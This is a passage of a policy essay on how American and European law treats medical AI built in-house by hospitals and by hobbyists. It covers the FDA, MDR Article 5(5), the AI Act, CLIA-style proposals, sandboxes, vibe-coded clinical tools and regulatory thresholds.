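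The argument about distribution is stronger. A maker must submit a 510(k) before commercial distribution, and a hospital that keeps a model on its own servers has not offered it to anyone. But the statute's prohibitions on adulterated and misbranded devices cover more than sales. In the case of the urologist who reused needle guides, the court held that a doctor can hold a device "for sale" by using it on patients. That reasoning could extend to a hospital that uses its own model in consultations it charges for.

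FDA oversight can also extend to organizations that don't market across state lines, although Penn LDI says it covers only firms that do. In *United States v. Regenerative Sciences* (2014), a Colorado clinic argued that its stem cell treatment was a local medical procedure. A federal appeals court disagreed, partly because one ingredient had come from another state. That case concerned drugs and biological products, but the same statute governs devices, and a hospital's model may well include software or run on equipment from out of state.

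The clinic also argued that it was practising medicine, which the states regulate, and lost on that point too. Congress has told the FDA not to interfere when practitioners prescribe or administer a "legally marketed device" to their patients. This protects a doctor who uses an authorised device in an unapproved way, but it is much less clear that it protects one who uses an unauthorised device.

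Practitioners who make devices for their own practice are exempt from registration, and this exemption may help hospitals more. It refers to licensed individuals, not hospitals, but the FDA has read it fairly generously in its guidance on mobile medical apps. Under that guidance, a doctor who writes an app and shares it with colleagues in a group practice is not a manufacturer, but becomes one by promoting the app to doctors generally. A dermatology department is rather like a group practice, but a hospital system with 20 sites and a software team is not.

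Hospitals are not exempt from device regulation simply because they are hospitals. In 2000 the FDA announced that it would apply the same device requirements to hospitals that reprocess single-use devices as it did to companies. Hospitals that build AI are fairly safe in practice as long as the FDA chooses not to act against them, but their legal position is weaker than they seem to think.

### The ruling on laboratory tests

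The closest precedent concerns laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and performs itself instead of buying a kit. The FDA had long held that these tests were devices but generally chose not to enforce device requirements for them. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased out this enforcement discretion over four years and treated laboratories as manufacturers.

The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal district court in Texas struck down the rule nationwide. The judge held that a device is a physical product, while a laboratory-developed test is a service that trained professionals perform, even though they use devices to perform it. He also pointed out that Congress had already set up a separate system for regulating laboratories, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments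 (CLIA). The FDA did not appeal, and it formally withdrew the rule in September 2025.

A hospital could argue that its lesion model is likewise part of a service. The dermatologist examines the patient, consults the model and gives an opinion, and the patient pays for the opinion. The hospital's case looks even stronger if a device has to be a physical product, because a trained model has no physical form.

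This last step, however, would imply that no software is ever a device. Congress would then have had no reason to remove certain kinds of software from the definition of a device, as it did in 2016. The comparison with a service is also imperfect, because a laboratory test depends on staff who prepare the sample and interpret the result, whereas a finished model produces its label without them and would do the same in any other hospital.

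Congress also has not created an equivalent of CLIA for hospital software. The judge could strike down the FDA's rule knowing that another federal agency would still inspect the laboratories. If a court applied his reasoning to hospital-built AI, no federal agency would be responsible for inspecting it. His reasoning does not bind other courts. The ruling makes it riskier for the FDA to regulate hospitals' models as a class, but the agency could still bring a case against a single hospital.

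### Europe's conditions for in-house devices

European law addresses the question directly. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution make and use its own device without a CE mark or a notified body. The device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in the regulation's first annex, and the institution has to satisfy eight conditions:

| Condition in Article 5(5) | What it means for the lesion model |
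| --- | --- |
| (a) No transfer to another legal entity | The hospital may not give a copy to a separately incorporated hospital |
| (b) An appropriate quality management system | Staff follow set procedures for training, testing and releasing each version |
| (c) No equivalent product on the market meets the patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance | The hospital explains in writing why a certified product will not do |
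| (d) Information for the national authority on request | The hospital justifies making and using the model |
| (e) A public declaration | The hospital identifies itself and the model, and discloses any safety requirement it does not fully meet |
| (f) Documentation of design, manufacture and performance | An inspector can check from the file whether the model meets the safety requirements |
| (g) Manufacture that follows the documentation | The version in the clinic is the version in the file |
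| (h) Review of experience in use | Doctors look for missed cancers, and the hospital corrects the model |

A member state may inspect the hospital, ask for more information or restrict a type of device. The exemption does not cover devices made on an "industrial scale", which the MDR does not define. This limit is hard to apply to software, because a hospital makes a model once, however many patients the hospital serves.

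Condition (c) could be the hardest to meet. Skin Analytics has a Class III certificate for DERM, so a hospital would have to explain why DERM does not meet its patients' needs. A lower price would probably not be enough, because the condition concerns patients' needs and the product's performance. The hospital might argue that many of its patients have dark skin and that DERM performs less well on them, but it would need evidence, which could be hard to gather because melanomas on dark skin are rare. Even a good justification may not last, since a company can release a better product the following year.

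This condition protects patients from an amateur version of a device that already works. It also protects manufacturers, who would otherwise pay for certification while hospitals copied their products. However, a hospital may have to buy a product it considers only just adequate.

The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would loosen these rules. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, it would remove some documentation requirements and let a hospital transfer an in-house device to another health institution in "duly justified cases". It would drop the condition about equivalent products only for in vitro diagnostics, which test samples such as blood and come under a separate regulation. The lesion model analyses skin photographs, so its hospital would still have to explain why it did not buy DERM.

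Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 5(5). Its older rules apply mainly to devices placed on the market, so a hospital that keeps a device within its own legal entity generally falls outside them.

### Whether the AI Act still applies

The AI Act has no exemption for in-house devices. A hospital that uses its own model on patients is both provider and deployer, and the research exemptions no longer apply once the model guides care.

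The high-risk duties, however, depend on whether the MDR requires an outside assessment by a notified body, and it requires none for a device that satisfies Article 5(5). On the plain wording, an in-house lesion model is therefore not high-risk, because the Act classifies a product by the assessment it must undergo, not by the danger it poses. A regulator could fairly criticise the law for this, since the model belongs to a class that normally needs a notified body and is no safer because a hospital made it.

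If this reading is right, a hospital that fails any of the eight conditions loses two exemptions. It then needs a notified body, and from August 2028 it must also meet the high-risk duties.

The Act also lists certain uses of AI as high-risk regardless of how the MDR treats them, including the triage of emergency patients. A hospital that built a model to decide who should be seen first in its emergency department would generally have the high-risk duties from December 2027, even if it never shared the model.

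### Proposals for a middle course

American hospitals have no counterpart to Article 5(5), but several people have proposed one. Scott Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should create a framework specifically for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

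A statute would give hospitals a more secure legal basis than enforcement discretion does, and it would settle the doubts that the laboratory ruling left. But a framework only for academic centres would not settle how the law treats a community hospital that builds a model. Congress could keep community hospitals under ordinary device law, which would in effect stop most of them from building models, or it could leave their legal position as uncertain as it is now.

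Weissman and two colleagues, Daniel Herman and Jenna Reece, would instead adapt CLIA, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs. They proposed this in *npj Digital Medicine* in December 2024, about a week after another group published a similar idea. Under CLIA, a director is accountable for each laboratory's work. Staff must verify that a test works in their own laboratory and keep monitoring it, and outsiders review their work. The requirements grow with the complexity of the test and the harm an error could cause, so a cancer test needs much more oversight than a pregnancy test.

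Under this scheme, a named person in the hospital would be responsible for the lesion model. That person would have to show that the model worked on the hospital's own patients and cameras before doctors relied on it, and then check it regularly. Penn LDI reports that the three also want firms that host clinical AI to take some responsibility. They acknowledge that nobody has settled who would pay, and they expect some record-system vendors to call the scheme too burdensome.

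Supporters of CLIA can cite its record with tests that laboratories develop themselves. AMP (2026), the molecular pathologists' association that sued the FDA, told CMS in September that these tests had performed excellently for a decade or more in proficiency surveys, in which an outside body sends laboratories samples and compares their answers. AMP has an interest in avoiding FDA oversight because its members develop and run such tests, but its evidence comes from surveys that the laboratories did not grade themselves.

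However, CLIA mainly ensures that a laboratory measures accurately. It does not require the laboratory to show that the measurement is useful for assessing a patient's health. Other researchers have often shown this already for a blood test, but for a new model it is the main thing in doubt. A lesion model could give the same answer to the same photograph every time and still miss a third of melanomas, so a version of CLIA for AI would also have to require evidence that the model's output is clinically useful.

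CLIA can also be slow to catch a bad laboratory. Federal inspectors found serious faults at the blood-testing company Theranos in late 2015, about two years after it had begun testing members of the public. CLIA may also soon weaken. Kaitlin Sundling, a pathologist, reports in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (2026) that pathologists expect CMS to propose deregulation. ADLM (2026), an association for laboratory medicine, has asked CMS to hold AI tools used in laboratories to the same standards of validation and monitoring as other tests.

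University of California Health, which runs six academic health centres, prefers regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator permits an experiment for a limited time under agreed safeguards. Its 2026 letter to the US health department, *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes*, proposes letting hospitals and companies register a new way of providing care that uses AI and receive temporary approval after an evaluation. They would have to define safety measures, plan how to gather evidence, report their results and show that clinicians oversaw the work.

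UC Health argues that without a regulatory sandbox, hospitals limit themselves to small changes because they cannot tell what regulators will allow. It cites Utah's sandbox, which permitted a trial of AI that renews prescriptions, and says the trial's evaluation will address critics' doubts about safety. It may, but patients bear the risk until the evaluation is finished. A state can also suspend only its own rules, so Utah can relax its prescribing requirements but cannot exempt a hospital from the federal device statute. UC Health's other example, a federal programme that tests AI agents for patients with heart failure, has the FDA's cooperation.

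The sandbox is broader than the other proposals because it covers care from any source, and narrower because it covers only new kinds of care. It would suit a hospital that wanted the lesion model to discharge patients without a dermatologist. It would do less for the many ordinary models that hospitals already run and do not regard as experiments. Health department officials held a webinar in June 2026 on the consultation that UC Health had answered, but did not report on the comments, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). States have meanwhile gone ahead with their own sandboxes. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, considers the lack of proof that the tools work a bigger obstacle than policy.

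### Who checks the hospital

All three proposals rely on hospitals to do much of the checking, and hospitals differ greatly in how well they can do it. *How Academic Medical Centers Govern AI Prediction Tools* (Nong, Hamasha and colleagues, 2024) identified three approaches. Some centres had thorough procedures for evaluating models, and others were adapting procedures written for older software. In the rest, one person decided whether to use a model, with no consistent requirements for evaluating it. Even well-resourced centres had trouble finding and managing problems, according to *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* in Becker's Hospital Review.

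Smaller hospitals will probably find it even harder. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have issued guidance that recommends testing models on local patients and monitoring them in use. OR Manager (2025) reported that legal scholars writing in *JAMA* thought this might be merely aspirational for many hospitals.

Besides the expense, a small hospital has fewer patients to test its model on. If the lesion model catches 90 per cent of the cancers confirmed in a year, a hospital with 200 confirmed cancers can put the model's true sensitivity between about 85 and 93 per cent, but a hospital with 20 cannot rule out a sensitivity as low as 70 per cent. The smaller hospital could follow every recommendation and still not know whether its model was any good. *Bridging the Gap Between Developers and Implementers in Health AI* (2025) suggests using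 outside organisations for training, monitoring and gathering evidence. These organisations could pool results from several hospitals that use the same model, but if only one small hospital uses a model, there are no other results to pool.

Self-policing is a problem even at hospitals with plenty of expertise. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper by surgeons, recommends a chief health AI officer, similar to CLIA's laboratory director, who would vet models, monitor their performance and retire the bad ones. But when the hospital built the model, the officer may have to tell senior colleagues to switch off something they spent two years building. The hospital may also hope to sell the model later, which DHInsights lists as one motive for building.

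Hospitals' own arguments about commercial AI are a reason for outside oversight of the AI they build themselves. Groups representing healthcare providers told the FDA in October that technology companies should be responsible for the safety of generative devices because a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). If that is right, a hospital that makes a tool should accept the same responsibility. The American Medical Association now assigns separate duties to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). A hospital that builds its own model is both the developer and the healthcare organisation, so it lacks the check that two separate parties could provide on each other.

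Lawsuits may supply some of the missing pressure. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers for defective design or failure to warn. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* notes that such proposals matter a great deal to healthcare organisations that develop AI in-house.

A model can also be safe where it was built and unsafe elsewhere. *The New Gravity* describes a pneumonia-detection model that had partly learned to recognise image features specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so these features helped it guess the diagnosis. Like the rulers beside melanomas, such a shortcut goes unnoticed in tests at the hospital that built the model, where it may do little harm. This is a good reason to restrict transfers, as Article 5(5) does, although a receiving hospital could remove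 much of the danger by carefully testing the model on its own patients.

### The lesion model leaves home

Suppose a hospital's dermatologists build the lesion model to help them assess moles they already find suspicious. They use it for two years, share it with a sister hospital and then license it to others. In the table, the AI Act's high-risk duties are assumed to apply already.

| Stage | United States | EU: MDR | EU: AI Act |
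| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used in the hospital that built it | Hospitals rarely seek authorisation; **unsettled** whether they need it | No notified body if the hospital meets all eight conditions | Applies, but probably not as high-risk |
| Shared with a sister hospital in the same legal entity | Much the same | Probably still in-house | Much the same |
| Shared with a sister hospital that is a separate legal entity | **Unsettled**, but easier to defend within one corporate group | In-house exemption ends | Probably high-risk |
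| Licensed to other hospitals for a fee | Needs authorisation | Needs a certificate | High-risk |

The two systems treat sharing between related hospitals differently. The American definition of commercial distribution excludes transfers between affiliated companies, so separately incorporated hospitals in one group may be able to share a model without distributing it commercially. But that exception seems to have been written for factories moving stock, and a court might not extend it to a model that doctors use on patients. Under the MDR, any transfer to another legal entity ends the exemption, however closely the two hospitals work together. Two sites of one large trust could therefore share the model, while two small neighbouring hospitals that are separate legal entities could not. The proposed revision would let the neighbours apply the "duly justified" exception.

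The hospital might try to avoid a transfer by keeping the model on its own server. Suppose the sister hospital sends photographs, and the first hospital's dermatologists run the model and write an opinion. The dermatologists are then giving a consultation, and the device is arguably still used only where it was made. If the sister hospital's doctors log in and read the labels themselves, they are using the device in another institution, even though no copy has moved. The consultation is also safer, because the doctors who see the output know the model's weaknesses.

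If the hospital licenses its AI to others, device regulation clearly applies in both systems. In the United States, the hospital could probably use the 510(k) route that the FDA opened in March 2026 for dermatologists' devices. Test cases from the sister hospital could be valuable for that submission because that site did not supply the training data.

Two years of use may still give the hospital less evidence than it expects. Doctors seldom biopsy lesions that look harmless, so the hospital could use its records to count the model's false alarms but not the cancers it missed. To count those, the hospital would have to follow up the patients it had reassured. It could have planned that follow-up before photographing the first patient, but American law does not clearly require this, because the model was not for sale at that stage.

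## Should the line follow commerce or risk?

Whether a product is for sale is an imperfect guide to how much harm it can do. A hospital's lesion model can affect thousands of patients before anyone sells a copy, while a harmless app with 50 paying customers is a commercial product. Sale still has advantages as a legal test. Sellers typically have more reason than hobbyists to exaggerate what their products do, and they earn money that can pay for a review, which hobbyists typically don't.

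### Four reasons to leave hobbyists alone

The case for regulating hobby projects lightly has four premises: the person who builds the software bears its risks, few other people are exposed, a review would cost more than the project could cover, and nobody could police private use without intruding on people's homes. All four are true of a programmer who checks their own moles with software they wrote, but they become less convincing once other people rely on the software.

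Hobbyists often build for people who cannot judge the risk themselves. AndroidAPS, one of the open-source insulin systems, began in 2016 as one man's program for a relative with type 1 diabetes, according to its *Introduction to APS and AAPS*. Business Insider (2026) reported on people who had used AI to make apps that help them care for ageing parents. A small child or a parent with dementia bears the risk of software that somebody else chose. Defenders can reply that families already make such decisions without a licence. A father who works out his daughter's insulin dose by hand can also get it wrong, and the law intervenes only if he is neglectful. This argument is persuasive when the software replaces a parent's own estimate, but much weaker when it replaces a doctor, for example if a parent cancels an appointment because the lesion model labelled a child's mole "not suspicious".

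A hobby project can also grow large. AndroidAPS now has about 10,000 users. If 100,000 people each checked one lesion with a free app, at the rates assumed earlier for home users, 2,000 lesions would be cancers and the app would miss 200 of them. The argument that popular code attracts more people to check it has some force for insulin formulas that anyone can read, but reading a trained model's weights will not show which melanomas it misses. Regulators could wait to act until a project spreads, but then the exemption would depend on the number of users, not on whether the project is a hobby.

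Most hobbyists cannot afford a full review, which carries a fee of thousands of dollars before the cost of any study. That is a good reason to exempt them from the full procedure, but not from every test. A hospital could test the lesion model in a study supervised by an ethics committee, or a regulator could allow limited use under supervision, as some of the proposals for hospitals would. Some checks also cost very little. In Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop*, a patient reports spending about £150 to test AI advice on insulin settings 490 times. Supervision, however, requires a hospital or regulator that will spend staff time on a stranger's project and accept some responsibility for it, and a patient with a good idea and no contacts may not find one.

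Regulators and the companies that run app stores can control what people download by acting where software is distributed. According to Diabettech, Apple requires drug dosage calculators in its store to come from a drug manufacturer, hospital, university, pharmacy or similar body, unless the FDA or a foreign counterpart has approved them. The rule is crude, because it would admit a careless calculator from a hospital and exclude an excellent one from a volunteer. People can also get around it by building an app from source code. Still, it shows that controlling public release does not require monitoring private use.

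None of the four premises depends on whether anyone sells the software. If the programmer gives the lesion model away to 10,000 strangers through an app store, only the premise about cost still holds.

### When AI writes the software

Until recently, the skill needed to build medical software kept the number of hobbyists low. People can now describe a program in ordinary words and have a language model write it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this "vibe coding" in February 2025. Most of the documented medical cases since then are small and show what people built but not whether patients benefited.

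*Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) describes a calculator that counts the weeks since a patient's last eye injection. It took less than 15 minutes to make, and Ong, Livingstone and colleagues estimate that it saves about 30 seconds per patient. Another tool, the Cataract Calendar, produces a schedule of eye drops for patients to follow after surgery. It won a hackathon at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Patients have given feedback on it, but its makers have not yet tested whether it helps people take their drops.

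A Norwegian general practitioner with no formal training in software engineering built a chatbot and used it in consultations. Nassehi (2026), in *Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care*, reports that his chatbot took histories from about 20 patients over a month in autumn 2025. It seemed most useful for online consultations and for patients with psychological or social problems. He later dropped it because it took too much work to run and simpler tools were good enough for routine use. Pursuit's *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps without writing a line of code* describes an Australian GP's home-made apps. AuntMinnie's *Imaging fellow tries vibe coding to solve radiology challenges* covers radiology researchers who built several tools, including one for looking up the safety of contrast agents. They cautioned that they had not thoroughly checked the tools for errors, and one of them advised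 using such tools for research but not for diagnosis.

Anthropic (2026), which sells coding models, promotes a talk about a cardiologist who used its model Claude to build a patient follow-up platform in seven days. The cardiologist, Michał Nedoszytko, has worked in computer science for more than 20 years, according to ICT&health's *Doctors can now turn ideas into working AI tools in days* (2026), and he told ReachMD that he had been "coding all my life". His project is evidence of how fast an experienced programmer can now work, but not strong evidence of what an ordinary doctor could do. A cardiologist, apparently the same one, has since written in *NEJM AI* about what his week-old demonstration left out, according to Loading Dose AI's *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026).

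There is even less evidence of harm to patients. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi (2026) write in *The VIBE-HI framework* that neither the FDA's adverse-event database nor the academic literature contains a documented incident traceable to a vibe-coded clinical tool. They think this is because the practice is so new. The database would probably miss such incidents anyway, since a home-made tool often has no manufacturer to report them.

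Leaks of private data are better documented. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found sensitive corporate data in about 5,000 exposed items that people had made with AI coding tools. Red Access said one was a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Axios itself verified a different one, with details of a health company's clinical trials across Britain. Two of the platforms replied that a public app is not in itself a security failure, and one said users can make an app private with a single click. That is fair, but the researchers said some tools made apps public by default, and a nurse who has never built software may not know there is a setting to change.

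### A patient tests the AI advisers

The most detailed evidence of clinical risk comes from Diabettech, a blog on diabetes technology written by a patient. Other patients have begun connecting language models to their home-built insulin systems to count carbohydrates or suggest settings. In *A world of pure imagination*, the blogger reports giving one model the same photograph of a paella 510 times and getting estimates from 78 to 213 grams of carbohydrate. At one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, the highest estimate would call for 13.5 more units than the lowest. His other post gives a wider range for a paella, 55 to 484 grams, but doesn't say how many models it covers.

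He also tested TuneMyBG, a £4.49-a-month app. Diabettech describes how the app packaged a user's pump and glucose data for a chatbot, checked the reply and displayed a verdict on each of 23 settings. He ran his own data through the process 490 times, using eleven models. The models read the data correctly but disagreed about what to do. Four recommended no change. Another proposed 14 different values for how far one unit of insulin lowers his glucose, ranging from 30 to 180. His current setting was 56. The lowest value would have nearly doubled every correction dose, and the highest would have cut it by two thirds. A customer who ran the process once would have seen one answer, with no sign that another run might give a different one. The developer withdrew the app and refunded subscribers after he published his results. He tested only one person's data, but that is enough to show that a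 single answer from such an app could be badly wrong.

European law may discourage the safest way of offering this kind of advice. A developer who runs the model as a hosted service can record its answers, see how much they vary and quickly withdraw a bad version. A developer who only publishes code for users to connect to their own AI accounts doesn't see the answers. Diabettech argues that offering the hosted service makes the developer a manufacturer under the MDR, even if the service is free, while publishing the code does not. That claim is too certain about free services, since the MDR still requires a commercial activity, but a cautious volunteer might well publish only the code, which would leave nobody able to monitor the advice.

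AI coding also weakens the premise that hobbyists knowingly accept the risk. Someone who assembled an insulin system by hand learned a good deal about it, but Alqheedan and Alzughaibi warn that people who deploy code they have never read cannot explain it or foresee how it will fail. Even people who know the subject well can find AI-written code hard to check. The Diabettech author used AI to write a method for estimating when a dose of insulin has its strongest effect, and the method produced a plausible figure for every participant. He then tested it on simulated data with a known answer, and withdrew the results because the method could not reliably find that answer.

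Controlling distribution also becomes less effective. Someone who cannot find a dosing app in a store may be able to get a coding model to write one, and a hobbyist can share a page of instructions instead of a program. The companies behind coding models could refuse such requests, but that would also block patients who want a tool only for themselves, and these patients have the strongest case for being left unregulated.

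### Users, harm, revenue and computing power

A law could apply once a product has a certain number of users, whether or not anyone sells it. This would cover free software that becomes widely used, but someone who publishes code may not know how many people run it. The threshold would also leave the first users unprotected, however dangerous the product was.

Regulators could also draw the line by how badly a product could hurt someone, which is already the basis of device classes. Ong and colleagues propose three tiers for tools that clinicians build with AI. A personal tool that uses no patient data and doesn't affect clinical decisions needs testing only by its maker. A departmental tool needs a second person to check its logic and a named person to maintain it. A tool needs formal validation and the institution's approval if patients use it, it handles identifiable data, or it could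 directly influence care. Ong and colleagues also say that nobody should create a high-stakes regulated device by vibe coding alone.

Their own example shows how hard the sorting can be. They put the injection calculator in the lowest tier, although doctors use the interval it calculates to schedule the next injection. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi have a stricter scheme with four tiers, based on whether a tool handles patient data, whether it informs treatment, whether a clinician can verify its output and how many people it affects. The worst of these four factors decides the tier, so a tool with a dangerous function cannot get a lower tier by having few users. Neither scheme has yet been shown to prevent harm.

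The number of users and the severity of harm matter for different reasons. Suppose an insulin tool causes one serious overdose per 1,000 years of combined use. With 10,000 users, it would cause about ten a year, which is a public health problem. A single user would be very unlikely to have one in any given year, but would face the same risk as each of the 10,000.

Recent laws on the most advanced AI models base their coverage on the developer's size and the computing power used in training. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose "foundation" model with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations such as additions). According to National Law Review, the law's most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million in response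 to opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The original version combined the same computing threshold with a training-cost threshold of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version keeps the computing threshold but adopts California's revenue test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

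The EU's AI Act has no revenue test for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that generates text, images or video generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate smaller models, based partly on their reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

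The lesion model falls far below all of these thresholds. Adapting a standard image model to several thousand photographs might take about 10¹⁶ operations, one ten-billionth of the American threshold. Regulators can estimate computing power before release, and it is a rough guide to what a general-purpose model might be able to do, but it is almost useless for judging a narrow medical tool. California's law also addresses a different kind of danger. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an app that missed 200 melanomas in 200 different homes would be unlikely to qualify.

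Three products show how the tests differ. *Software for One* (Waxman, 2026) describes the first, a real hobby app that turns a sleep consultant's plan into a nap schedule for Waxman's baby, which he shares with his wife and their nanny. The other two are hypothetical: a volunteer's free app that recommends insulin settings to 10,000 people, and a small company's paid app that reminds a million customers to put on sunscreen. The table applies each test as if it were the only one in the law.

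| Test | Family nap app | Free insulin app | Paid sunscreen app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial supply | Exempt | Exempt or **unsettled** | Covered |
| More than 1,000 users | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Could cause serious injury | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Revenue above $500 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Training above 10²⁵ operations | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Severity is the only test that separates the dangerous product from the two harmless ones. But on its own, it would also cover a patient who wrote the insulin app and never shared it, and the premises about risk and privacy are strongest for that patient. A law could avoid this by applying only when a product could cause serious injury and people outside the builder's household use it. It could then add duties as the number of users grew. Commerce would still help decide who can be made to pay for a full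 review.

### Who can afford a review

Many companies and some economists make the opposite complaint, that review already costs too much, and that the cost protects large firms from competition and keeps useful tools from patients. Their reasoning is sound but incomplete. Small firms pay reduced FDA fees, but their clinical studies need as many patients as a large company's, and a large company can spread the cost over more sales.

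Some evidence supports the complaint. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that, among high-risk devices, the first of a new kind spent 34 per cent longer in American review than later ones, or about seven months. Small firms were less likely to be first, as one would expect if delay is hardest on companies with little cash. Patients can lose out too. Tidepool waited two years for clearance while patients were already using the unauthorised version of Loop.

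However, a shorter wait is not always better for patients. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared coronary stents in the United States with those in the EU, where manufacturers had to do less testing before sale. They estimated that the American requirements were close to the best balance between the benefits of testing and the drawbacks of delay, and that the EU would have benefited from more testing. The best balance for AI software could be different, because software is cheaper to develop than a stent and easier to correct once in use.

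Review is also only one reason large firms dominate health software. Robert Pearl, a physician, observes that large organisations have built nearly all of it, and hopes coding models will let doctors make their own tools or hire inexpensive developers. Healthy Debate's *The software we deserve* (2025) similarly argues that vibe coding could help smaller organisations compete, and notes that introducing a record system can cost a large hospital group close to $100 million. But basic record systems generally need no premarket review, so review cannot explain why a few vendors dominate that market. The expense of installing and replacing them is a more likely cause. A regulator did not cause Nassehi's chatbot to fail either.

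Lighter rules can favour established firms. Harrison.ai's petition would have exempted only companies that already had a clearance, leaving newcomers to go through the full procedure. Exempting small developers instead would help newcomers, but it would also have exempted TuneMyBG, whose small developer could harm a customer just as a large company could.

Stern's study found that reviews were shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests a safer remedy. For lesion models, the agency could publish the minimum scores it expects and arrange for an independent body to hold a secret set of test photographs for use with all companies' models. This would probably help a two-person company more than a large one, which can already afford consultants who know what reviewers want.
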